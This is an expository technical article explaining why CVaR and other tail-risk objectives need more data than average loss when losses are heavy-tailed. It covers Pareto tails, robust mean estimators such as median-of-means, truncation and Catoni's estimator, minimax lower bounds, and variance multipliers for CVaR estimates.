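# Why tail-risk objectives are harder to learn than average loss when data are heavy-tailed

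## Average loss, tail loss and heavy-tailed data

In machine learning, a loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. It may be the squared difference between a predicted price and the real one, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most models are trained to have a low average loss. With a tail-risk objective, a model is trained to have low losses in the worst cases, say the worst 1%, which suits problems where a few very bad outcomes matter more than many ordinary ones. This takes more data, because only the worst cases bear directly on the objective and so fewer examples are useful. The shortage is more serious when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values occur often enough to dominate averages.

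### Expected loss, VaR and CVaR

Let L be the loss on an example drawn at random. The expected loss, E[L], is the average of L over the whole data distribution. A tail objective also depends on α, the fraction of worst outcomes it covers, so α = 0.01 means the worst 1%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold where this tail begins, defined as the smallest t for which P(L > t) is at most α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst α fraction of outcomes. Both measures come from finance, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall and authors often quote 1 − α instead of α, so a "99% CVaR" in a banking text is CVaR at α = 0.01.

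Suppose, for example, that nine of ten equally likely losses equal 1 and the other equals 50. The expected loss is 59/10 = 5.9. At α = 0.1 the tail is the single 50, so CVaR is 50. At α = 0.2 the tail holds the 50 and one of the 1s, so CVaR is (50 + 1)/2 = 25.5. VaR is 1 in both cases, because only a tenth of the losses exceed 1.

If the 50 becomes 5,000, the expected loss rises to 500.9 and CVaR at α = 0.1 rises to 5,000, while VaR stays at 1. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, regard this insensitivity as a strength or a weakness depending on the purpose. VaR estimates are more stable because they don't depend on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate, but a decision-maker who watches only VaR can take on enormous losses without noticing. CVaR includes those losses, but its estimates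 become less accurate when the extreme tail is poorly modelled.

Many texts, including *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026), define CVaR as E[L | L ≥ VaR], which can give the wrong value when outcomes tie. In the ten-loss example every loss is at least 1, so at α = 0.1 this definition gives the mean, 5.9, instead of the correct value, 50. Conditioning on L > VaR can also fail. At α = 0.2 it gives 50 instead of 25.5. The correct definition splits the tied outcome and counts only as much of it as is needed to fill the fraction α. In an example from Sarykalin and colleagues with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, the two largest losses count in full and the third largest counts by half, so their weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. For a continuous loss distribution, ties have probability zero and all these definitions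 agree. The results of Mulumudi and colleagues do not depend on the faulty definition, because they use a different formula that is valid with or without ties.

### Two formulas for CVaR

That formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR = min over θ of { θ + E[(L − θ)₊] / α }

Here θ is a trial threshold, and (L − θ)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds θ, or zero if it does not. Raising θ by a small step increases the first term by that step and decreases the second by the step times P(L > θ)/α. The expression therefore decreases as θ rises, until the fraction of losses above θ has fallen to α, which happens at the VaR. There the expression equals the VaR plus the average excess over it within the tail, which is the tail average.

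For the ten losses at α = 0.2, θ = 0 gives 29.5, θ = 1 gives 25.5, and θ = 10 gives 30. At α = 0.1, every θ from 1 to 50 gives 50. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved, for loss distributions without jumps, that the minimising values form an interval whose left endpoint is the VaR, and this also holds in this discrete example.

The formula is useful in training because an algorithm can minimise over θ and the model's parameters together, without finding the VaR first. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the joint problem is convex too.

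CVaR can equivalently be written as a worst-case average. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as the largest value of E_Q[L] over all distributions Q that give no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability. In effect, an adversary reweights the data to make the average loss as large as possible under that cap. With ten losses and α = 0.2, the adversary can raise any outcome's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The average is largest with half the weight on the 50 and half on a 1, which again gives 25.5. At α = 1, no outcome's probability can increase, so the weights stay the same and CVaR equals the expected loss.

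In the reweighting form, the adversary can shift all the weight onto any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. The model's average loss on that subgroup therefore cannot exceed CVaR, whoever is in it and whether or not anyone has labelled it. This is a large part of CVaR's appeal when the mix of cases may change after training. The reweighting form also implies that, for a non-negative loss, CVaR is at most E[L]/α, so it is finite whenever the expected loss is, however heavy the tail. However, a finite CVaR can still be hard to estimate.

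### Heavy tails and the Pareto law

"Heavy-tailed" has several definitions. Probabilists often use it for any distribution whose tail falls off more slowly than an exponential, including some, such as the log-normal, whose moments are all finite. For questions about sample size, the moments matter most. The moment of order p of a loss L is E[L^p], and a loss is heavy-tailed here when extreme values are so frequent that higher moments, sometimes even the variance, are infinite.

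The standard model is the Pareto law, P(L > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The power a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The moment of order p equals a/(a − p) when p is below a and is infinite otherwise, so the mean is finite only for a above 1 and the variance only for a above 2. Some authors describe the tail by a shape parameter ξ, which for heavy tails is 1/a. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) requires ξ below 1 for a finite tail average, which is the same condition as a above 1.

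The running examples use index values a = 3 and a = 1.5. For the Pareto law, VaR is α^(−1/a) and CVaR is a/(a − 1) times VaR, which gives the following figures.

| Pareto loss | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.5 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.75 | infinite |
| VaR at α = 0.01 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 7.0 | 64.6 |
| Share of total loss from the worst 1% | 4.6% | 21.5% |
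| Chance of a loss above 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected losses differ by a factor of two and the CVaRs by a factor of more than nine. The reason is the average overshoot, which is how far losses above a threshold t exceed it on average. Under an exponential law, the average overshoot is the same at every threshold. Under the Pareto law, it is t/(a − 1), which grows with the threshold and equals half of t at index 3 and twice t at index 1.5. Under the Pareto law, therefore, the losses above a threshold are never all of similar size, however high the threshold is.

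A distribution with a tail index of 3 is heavy-tailed but has finite variance. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a tail index of 3 and a variance of 3, and only its moments of order 3 and above do not exist. This is easy to get wrong. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on estimation from contaminated data, corrects a claim in an earlier version of the manuscript that this distribution has no second moment.

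Theorems about heavy-tailed learning usually assume a moment condition (p, M) rather than an exact Pareto law. The condition requires E[L^p] to be at most M for every model under consideration. Mulumudi and colleagues write p as 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1. The Pareto loss with index 3 satisfies the condition at p = 2 with M = 3. The Pareto loss with index 1.5 satisfies it at p = 1.25 with M = 6, but not at p = 1.5, where the moment is infinite.

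### Learning from a sample

A learner has only n examples from the data distribution. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a class of candidate models, the one with the lowest value of the objective on those examples. For the mean objective, this is the model with the lowest average training loss. For CVaR, the learner replaces the expectation in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the sample average and minimises over the model and θ together.

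Excess risk is the learned model's objective value minus that of the best model in the class, with both computed over the full distribution rather than the sample. The best model depends on the objective. Suppose the class contains two models, one with the ten losses above and one with a loss of 8 on every example. The first has the lower expected loss (5.9 against 8), but the second has the lower CVaR at α = 0.1 (8 against 50). Choosing the first model therefore gives an excess risk of zero for expected loss and 42 for CVaR.

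Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to bring the error below a given level ε with a given confidence, say 95%. Comparing the sample complexity of CVaR with that of the mean requires choosing between absolute and relative error. Absolute error is in the units of the loss, while relative error is a fraction of the quantity being estimated and does not change when losses are converted from dollars to cents. In the index-1.5 case, an absolute error of 0.3 is a tenth of the expected loss but less than half a percent of CVaR at α = 0.01. A tenth of that CVaR would be about 6.5, more than twice the expected loss. Requiring equal absolute error is therefore much stricter for the CVaR learner than requiring equal relative error, and the choice can greatly change how many times more data CVaR appears to need. Excess risk bounds normally use absolute error.

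### Heavy-tailed losses in practice

Squared error and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually happened, have no upper limit, so they can have heavy tails. Noisy targets are one source. Squaring halves the tail index, so if the error in a regression problem has index 3, the squared error has index 1.5. Noise with finite variance can therefore produce a loss with infinite variance, and the same problem can give either of the running cases, depending on whether the loss is the absolute error or its square. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) fitted the squared errors of several machine-learning regression datasets and found some with very heavy tails.

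In *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, Du and Chen (2026) trained world models on compressed video of twelve simulated control tasks and measured their log loss on held-out transitions. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. On a pendulum swing-up task, the median loss was −0.74 (log loss can be negative for continuous data), the mean was about 2,840 and the maximum was 3 × 10⁸. Around 0.001% of the transitions, a handful out of at most several hundred thousand, accounted for 90% of the total loss. Removing the largest 0.1% of losses lowered the mean to −0.74.

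The same experiment suggests that such a tail depends on the fitted model as much as on the data. A simpler Gaussian model had a median loss of only 0.82 on the 64 pendulum transitions where the main model did worst. On a walking task, the main model had no extreme tail, and its largest loss was 1.49. On a reaching task, capping one set of the model's coefficients reduced the largest loss from 1.4 × 10⁸ to 193. Du and Chen also warn that large observed losses do not establish infinite moments. They are right, because every finite sample has a finite variance, so a sample can at most make infinite variance plausible.

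Costs can be heavy-tailed as well. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At list prices, a session cost $9.70 on average, $0.61 at the median and $178 at the 99th percentile. The 99th percentile is the VaR at α = 0.01, so CVaR is at least $178, and the most expensive 1% of sessions must account for at least 18% of all spending. The durations of tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a program or edits a file, were even more lopsided. The 4% of calls that lasted over a minute took up 85% of the total time, so they averaged about 21 times the overall mean. These data measure running costs and time, not failures, but losses in a costly-failure problem would have a similarly shaped distribution.

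Heavy tails appear in training gradients as well as in losses. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavier-than-Gaussian gradient noise while pretraining nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. Gradient noise and loss are different quantities, so evidence about one does not establish the tail index of the other.

### Rare failures are not heavy tails

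A bounded loss cannot be heavy-tailed. If L never exceeds 1, no moment exceeds 1 either. With 0/1 error, for example, a model that fails on one example in a thousand has an expected loss of 0.001, and every higher moment is also 0.001. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.1, because failures make up a tenth of the worst 1% of examples. Failures are rare, so a learner may wait a long time to see one, but they all produce the same loss. A loss is heavy-tailed when the probability of large losses falls slowly as their size grows, which is a separate property from how often failures occur. A problem can have rare failures, heavy-tailed losses, or both, as when a system seldom fails but the size of the loss follows a Pareto law when it does.

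Running tail-estimation software will not reveal the confusion. *SHIFT* notes that the Hill estimator, a common method for estimating the tail index, returns a number even when the data are bounded. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the toxicity of text from four language models on a scale from 0 to 1, using 30,000 prompts for each model, and fitted the top 5% of scores. The estimated shapes ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2. A shape of 1.2 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Zhou then used a logit transform to put the scores on an unbounded scale, where a heavy tail is possible, and refitted the top 1%. The estimated shapes were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

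Another false alarm came from using too few prompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 tail observations from each, or about 31,400 prompts per model when the tail is the top 5%.

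## How well the average loss itself can be learned

Heavy tails also slow learning under the mean objective, so only the additional slowdown is due to using CVaR. The simplest version of the mean problem is to estimate a single fixed model's expected loss μ from its losses on n independent examples.

### Accuracy and confidence

If the losses have variance σ², the average of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n, so it typically misses μ by about that much. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. A guarantee must also specify a failure probability δ, the chance that the error exceeds the stated bound. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, limits the chance of an error above t to σ²/(nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives a bound of σ/√(nδ). At δ = 0.001 the bound is 31.6 × σ/√n, whereas 3.3 × σ/√n would be enough for Gaussian losses.

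In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2010) proved that Chebyshev's bound is nearly exact for the worst distribution with a given variance. Catoni also constructed an estimator whose error is at most about σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) for every such distribution, where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the chance of a larger error in one direction. For a total failure probability of 0.001, δ is 0.0005 and the factor in front of σ/√n is 3.9. The number of examples needed grows with the square of this factor, so the plain average needs about 66 times as many examples to give the same guarantee.

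A loss that equals 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.001 and a variance of almost exactly 1. A sample of 1,000 examples contains a large loss with probability about 0.001, and the sample average is then at least 1, about a thousand times the true mean. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's bound on the error of the sample average is also 1, so the bound is tight here. The bound for Catoni's estimator is about 0.12.

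This loss is not heavy-tailed, but a guarantee based on the variance alone must cover it. For every n and δ, there is a similar distribution for which the average's error is nearly as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the average approximately Gaussian as n grows, which Catoni suggests is one reason why its weakness went unnoticed for so long. The weakness also appears in less contrived cases. In Catoni's experiments with mixtures of two or three Gaussians and 100 to 2,000 observations, the new estimators could narrow confidence intervals by more than 25%.

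### How one loss moves the average

A single loss of about nt is enough to move the average of n losses by t. If the losses follow a Pareto law with tail index a, the chance that at least one is that large is about n × (nt)^(−a), which equals n^(1−a) t^(−a). This chance falls as a power of t, whereas with Gaussian losses the chance that the average is off by more than t falls exponentially in t².

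With tail index 3 and 1,000 examples, a single loss of about 100 shifts the average by 0.1, and roughly one in a thousand samples of this size contains a loss that large. Ordinary fluctuations cause errors of about 0.085 equally often, so the two sources of error are comparable at this confidence level. Chebyshev's bound at the same failure probability, δ = 0.001, is 0.87, which is far too pessimistic for this loss distribution. At a failure probability of one in a million, a single loss can cause an error of 1, compared with 0.13 from ordinary fluctuations. The gap between the plain average and a robust estimator therefore depends on the confidence required and on how close the real distribution is to the worst case.

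At index 1.5, the problem appears at any confidence level. One loss in a thousand exceeds 100, so a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such loss. The largest of 1,000 losses is typically around 100 and adds 0.1 to the average. The largest of 8,000 is typically around 400 and adds 0.05, so halving the contribution of the largest loss takes eight times as many examples.

In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) proved a general version for losses with a finite moment of order p, where 1 < p ≤ 2. If E|L − μ|^p is at most V, the average of n losses exceeds μ by more than t with probability at most 3V n^(1−p) t^(−p). They also gave a distribution with rare large values, like the one-in-a-million loss, for which this bound is tight up to a constant factor. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for t gives an error of (3V/δ)^(1/p) n^(−(p−1)/p).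 At p = 1.5 and δ = 0.001, the factor (1/δ)^(1/p) is 100. For the estimators described next, the corresponding factor is log(1/δ)^((p−1)/p), or 1.9.

### Truncation and median-of-means

Truncation replaces every loss above a threshold B with zero and averages the result. This introduces a bias, because the discarded losses contribute to the mean, but a higher threshold reduces it. If a non-negative loss L satisfies the moment condition (p, M), then L is at most L^p/B^(p−1) whenever it exceeds B, so the bias is at most M/B^(p−1).

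The remaining losses lie between 0 and B, and their second moment is at most M B^(2−p). Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, then limits the random error to √(2M B^(2−p) log(1/δ)/n) + B log(1/δ)/(3n). A higher threshold increases both terms. Choosing B = (Mn/log(1/δ))^(1/p) makes the bias and the two random terms the same order of magnitude, and their sum is about

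2.75 × M^(1/p) × (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

Bubeck and colleagues let the threshold grow as observations arrive and get the same expression with a constant of 4.

For the Pareto loss with index 1.5 (p = 1.25, M = 6), 10,000 examples and δ = 0.001 give a threshold of about 1,400 and an error bound of 2.7, which is large for a mean of 3. Much of the bound is slack, because it has to hold for every distribution that satisfies the same condition. For example, the bias term in the bound is 0.98, while the actual bias for this Pareto loss is 0.08.

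Truncation at this threshold requires values for p and M. Median-of-means, a method from the 1980s, requires neither. It splits the sample into k equal blocks, averages the losses within each block and returns the median of the k averages. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give a short proof of its error bound. With m = n/k examples in a block, Chebyshev's inequality puts each block average within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further from μ than this only if at least half the block averages are, and the expected share is at most a quarter. For independent blocks, the probability that at least half are is at most e^(−k/8). Taking k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ, and the error is then at most about σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

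At δ = 0.001, the median-of-means method splits the data into 56 blocks and takes the median of the block averages. A single enormous loss distorts only one block average, so it barely moves the median. Chebyshev's inequality is enough to show that each block average is close to the true mean with moderate probability, and taking the median over many blocks raises that probability to the required level.

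The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest losses and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, showed that k need only be about log(4/δ). For δ = 0.001, that means discarding nine losses from each end, whether the sample has a thousand examples or a million. Their guarantee also holds when the variance is infinite, and it automatically uses the moment of order between 1 and 2 that gives the best bound.

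Catoni's estimator keeps all the losses but gives extreme ones much less influence than the ordinary average does. The average is the value y at which the deviations L − y sum to zero. Catoni's estimator first transforms each deviation with a function that grows only logarithmically, then finds the y at which the transformed deviations sum to zero. The function's scale depends on the variance, so the user needs a known upper bound on the variance or an extra step that adapts to it.

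The table gives the guaranteed error in units of σ/√n for large samples, with δ as the total chance of a larger error.

| Estimator | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.5 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Median-of-means | 9.8 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.8 | 51.6 | 65.5 |
| Catoni's estimator | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

At 95% confidence, the plain average has a better guarantee than median-of-means or the trimmed mean. Median-of-means has a better guarantee than the average only above about 99.4% confidence (δ below about 0.006). These figures are proven limits on the error rather than typical errors, and the trimmed mean's constants in particular reflect how general the proof is. When some moment above the second is finite, Oliveira and colleagues bring the leading constant close to the best possible in large samples, but they acknowledge that the constants in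 their conditions are too large for practical use.

All three robust estimators need δ in advance to set the number of blocks, the amount of trimming or the scale. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable when finite variance is the only assumption, because no single estimator can then achieve errors of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) at widely different values of δ. If the third moment is also finite, median-of-means with about √n blocks achieves errors of this order over a wide range of δ.

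van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, fix the allowed error instead and ask how fast the failure probability can fall. With known variance, they construct an estimator that errs by more than Δ in a given direction with a probability of at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2), and they prove that no estimator has a faster exponential rate. For Δ = σ and n = 100, this is less than one in 10^15. For the plain average and its worst distribution, Catoni's lower bound gives about one in 200.

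### Why no estimator can do better

The lower bound on the error comes from two losses that can produce identical samples. Loss A is always 0. Loss B equals c with a small probability q and is otherwise 0, so its mean is qc. If all n examples are zero, any estimate is at least qc/2 away from one of the two means. If it is that far from A's mean, the estimator always fails on A. If it is that far from B's mean, the estimator fails on B whenever all n examples are zero, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability is about δ when q is about log(1/δ)/n.

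The moment condition limits how large c can be. For loss B, E[L^p] = q c^p, so the largest allowed value is c = (M/q)^(1/p). Half the gap between the means is then

½ M^(1/p) × (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p),

which matches the guarantee for truncation up to a constant. With p = 1.5, M = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, loss B equals about 28 on 0.7% of examples and has a mean of 0.19. One sample in a thousand contains no sign of it. Lugosi and Mendelson use a mirrored pair with rare values c and −c, which doubles the gap, but the version here also covers non-negative losses.

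At a fixed confidence level, therefore, the best possible error is of order M^(1/p) n^(−(p−1)/p). The error of the plain average depends on n in the same way. Robust estimators improve only the dependence on δ, so they cannot restore the 1/√n rate when the variance is infinite.

| Moment order p | Error falls like | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
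| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

Mulumudi and colleagues obtain the same exponent for CVaR, with an extra factor of 1/α in front.

### From one mean to a choice of model

A learner estimates the expected loss of many models and picks the model with the lowest estimate. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the excess risk is at most 2e, because the chosen model's estimate is no higher than the best model's and each is off by at most e. To keep the probability that any of N estimates fails to at most δ, the usual argument allows each a failure probability of δ/N. When N is large, even modest overall confidence can therefore require extreme confidence in each estimate. Catoni's example is choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which gives about 1.7 × 10^13 candidate models.

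For 1,000 models and an overall failure probability of 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality gives e = 141 × σ/√n for the plain average. For Catoni's estimator, a bound for finite classes in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2014) gives e = 4.6 × σ/√n.

For non-negative losses, this comparison overstates the disadvantage of the plain average. A non-negative loss has no extreme low values that could pull the average far down, so the average underestimates μ by more than t with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2E[L²])). Bad models therefore seldom appear much better than they are, even when there are many of them. We need Chebyshev's inequality only to bound the chance of overestimating the best model's loss, so the penalty for the plain average depends on 1/√δ, without the factor √N.

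That penalty can still occur. Suppose one model has the one-in-a-million loss of 1,000 and another has a loss of 0.9 on every example. In about one in a thousand samples of 1,000 examples, the rare loss appears and empirical risk minimisation selects the second model, which has an excess risk of about 0.9.

Brownlees and colleagues choose the model that minimises Catoni's estimate of the average loss instead of the training average. For infinite classes, they show that the excess risk depends on n and the complexity of the class in nearly the same way as for bounded losses, provided that every model's loss has a variance below a known limit. For squared error, this requires the prediction error to have a finite fourth moment, which excludes many heavy-tailed problems. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) covers the case where the variance of the loss is infinite.

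In *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2016) avoid the fourth-moment condition on the noise. They split the data into blocks and compare models in pairs, favouring the one with the lower average loss in most blocks. For linear regression with d coefficients and noise of variance σ², the tournament achieves an error of order σ√(d/n) with a failure probability that falls exponentially in d. Least squares, which is empirical risk minimisation for squared error, achieves that error only with constant confidence in the worst case. They find that least squares performs well when both inputs and noise have light tails, so the tournament's advantage is specific to heavy tails.

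If the noise has infinite variance, the expected squared error is infinite for every choice of coefficients, so it cannot be used to compare them. In *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far the fitted predictions are from those of the true linear model. Their method starts from a rough fit, sets the largest residuals to zero, fits the rest with a finite-variance method and repeats. When the noise has a finite moment of order p, the error with d coefficients and n samples is of order ((d + log(1/δ))/n)^((p−1)/p) with probability at least 1 − δ, which they prove is optimal. The method does not require knowing p or the scale of the noise, but the result requires inputs with finite fourth moments and a large enough sample. At p = 1.5, the error grows with d^(1/3), so having 100 coefficients instead of one multiplies it by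 about 4.6, compared with 10 when a robust mean estimator handles each coefficient separately.

### Corrupted examples

Robust mean estimators also tolerate some false data. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) proved that median-of-means is still optimal up to constants when an adversary inspects the sample of n records and replaces a fraction η of them. This holds when the losses have finite variance, and also when they have only a finite moment of order p below 2. Each false record can spoil at most one block, so the method works if there are comfortably more than 2ηn blocks, and it tolerates up to 40% false data. The corruption adds an error of order σ√η with finite variance, or η^((p−1)/p) times the scale of the losses with only p moments, and more data does not reduce it. With 1% of the records corrupted,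 the added error is of order 0.1σ with finite variance and 0.2 times the scale at p = 1.5.

The trimmed mean of Oliveira and colleagues has the same optimal dependence on η, but the user must know η to trim the required ηn additional losses from each end. On light-tailed data it is a better choice than median-of-means. De Juan and Mazuelas show that the extra error of median-of-means can be as large as η^(2/3) on such data, while trimming reduces it to about η√log(1/η). At η = 0.01, these errors are 0.046 and 0.021 before constants.

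*Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (Oliveira and Resende, 2023) extends trimming to whole classes of models. Its error bound adds a term for the complexity of the class to the terms for a single mean, and holds even when the variance is infinite. In the paper's experiments with synthetic data, regression based on trimmed means often outperformed both least squares and methods based on median-of-means.

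## Why a tail average takes more data to estimate

Estimating the CVaR of one fixed model also means averaging losses, but over far fewer of them. The plain estimate is the minimum over θ of the sample version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which equals the average of the nα largest losses when nα is a whole number. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, that is an average of 100 losses, and the other 9,900 only help locate the start of the tail. If the loss is heavy-tailed, those 100 losses also vary much more than 100 randomly chosen losses would. The learner also has to estimate the threshold, VaR, from the same sample, but this usually adds little error.

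### The variance of a CVaR estimate

Suppose for now that the learner knows VaR. With θ fixed at VaR, the estimate is

VaR + (1/(nα)) × Σ (Lᵢ − VaR)₊,

where the sum runs over all n examples. Only the excesses (L − VaR)₊ are random, so the variance of the estimate is

Var((L − VaR)₊) / (α²n).

The average loss has variance Var(L)/n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the sample multiplier, which is how many times more examples CVaR needs than the mean for the same standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate):

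Var((L − VaR)₊) / (α² Var(L)).

In large samples, the variance is the same when VaR must be estimated from the data. *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (Manistre and Hancock, 2005) derived a simple large-sample formula for actuaries and found that it also works well in finite samples. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) proved the result under weak conditions. The losses need a finite second moment on the tail side, and their distribution function must be continuous and strictly increasing at the VaR.

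The formula becomes easier to read after separating how many losses fall in the tail from how large they are. Let m be the average overshoot above VaR and s² the variance of the losses within the tail. The number of tail losses has mean nα and variance nα(1 − α). The sum of the excesses then has variance nαs² + nα(1 − α)m², and dividing by (nα)² gives

[s² + (1 − α)m²] / (nα).

The denominator is nα, where the formula for the mean has n, so nα acts as the effective sample size. The numerator, which replaces Var(L), combines the spread of the tail losses with the random variation in how many losses fall in the tail.

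*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) derives the same effective sample size by replacing each loss with an auxiliary variable whose mean is CVaR. For a continuous loss, this variable equals L/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere. The paper shows that for non-negative losses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the variable's sample average exceeds the plain CVaR estimate by at most a fraction √(2 log(1/δ)/(nα)) + log(1/δ)/(3nα). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this fraction is 25% at α = 0.01 and 2.5% at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean loss.

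### Multipliers for three loss distributions

The table applies the variance formula at α = 0.01 to a Gaussian loss with standard deviation 1, an exponential loss with mean 1 and the Pareto loss with index 3.

| | Gaussian | Exponential | Pareto, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one loss | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| VaR | 2.33 | 4.61 | 4.64 |
| CVaR | 2.67 | 5.61 | 6.96 |
| Average overshoot m | 0.34 | 1 | 2.32 |
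| Variance within the tail s² | 0.097 | 1 | 16.2 |
| n × variance of CVaR estimate | 21 | 199 | 2,149 |
| Multiplier, equal absolute error | 21 | 199 | 2,865 |
| Multiplier, equal relative error | not defined | 6.3 | 133 |

For the Pareto loss, VaR is 100^(1/3) = 4.64. Losses above a threshold follow the original Pareto law multiplied by that threshold, so the variance within the tail is 4.64² × 0.75 = 16.2. The average overshoot is half the threshold, 2.32. The numerator of the variance formula is 16.2 + 0.99 × 2.32² = 21.5, and dividing by α gives 2,149, which is 2,865 times the variance of a single loss (0.75).

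Scarcity contributes a factor of 100 to all three multipliers, and the remaining factor comes from the variability of losses in the tail. This second factor is 28.7 for the Pareto loss, 1.99 for the exponential and 0.21 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian factor is below 1 because Gaussian losses above the VaR lie close together, which offsets part of the scarcity. The exponential and Pareto losses have nearly the same VaR, so the gap between their multipliers, 199 and 2,865, comes almost entirely from the losses above it.

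The same steps work for any Pareto loss with finite variance. For an index a above 2, the multiplier is

α^(−(1 + 2/a)) × [1 + (1 − α)(a − 2)/a].

At a tail index of 3, the multiplier grows roughly as α^(−5/3), so shrinking the tail to a tenth of its size takes about 46 times as much data. For an exponential distribution, it takes about ten times as much.

| Multiplier | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
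|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, absolute error | 3.7 | 21 | 144 |
| Exponential, absolute error | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |
| Pareto index 3, absolute error | 60 | 2,865 | 133,300 |
| Exponential, relative error | 1.7 | 6.3 | 32 |
| Pareto index 3, relative error | 13 | 133 | 1,333 |

If losses have finite variance, the absolute multiplier is at most 1/α², or 10,000 at α = 0.01. This bound holds because the excesses of two losses over VaR never differ by more than the losses themselves, so Var((L − VaR)₊) is at most Var(L). For Pareto losses, the multiplier approaches the bound as the tail index falls towards 2.

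A related bound needs neither a finite variance nor a density at the VaR. CVaR is the average of the largest α share of quantiles, so the estimate's error is at most 1/α times the average gap between the sample's quantiles and the true ones. *Almost sure invariance principle for the Kantorovich distance* (2023) uses this bound to find how fast CVaR estimates converge for dependent data. The bound is loose for light tails because it also counts errors in quantiles far below the tail.

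The variance formula can also understate the chance of a large error when losses are heavy-tailed. With 10,000 examples, the CVaR estimate for the index-3 loss has a standard error of √(2,149/10,000) = 0.46. The estimate averages the 100 largest losses, so a loss of size x contributes about x/100. One in 10,000 datasets of this size contains a loss above 464, which alone adds more than 4.6 to the estimate, or ten standard errors. A Gaussian approximation would put the error exceeded once in 10,000 datasets at about 1.7. The mean has the same problem, but its Gaussian approximation improves with n, while CVaR's improves with nα, the number of losses averaged.

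### Absolute and relative error

Estimating the mean of the index-3 loss with a standard error of 0.05 takes 300 examples, and estimating its CVaR to the same precision takes about 860,000. If the standard error is instead set at 10% of the quantity being estimated, the mean takes 33 examples and CVaR takes about 4,400, or 133 times as many. About 44 of those 4,400 examples fall in the tail.

The multiplier for relative error is the multiplier for absolute error times (E[L]/CVaR)². For the Pareto loss, CVaR is exactly VaR times the mean, so this conversion divides the multiplier by VaR², which cancels the growth in the scale of the tail losses. The result is [1 + (1 − α)(a − 2)/a]/α, which lies between 1/α and 2/α for every index a above 2. In relative terms, therefore, these losses require more data mostly because tail samples are scarce.

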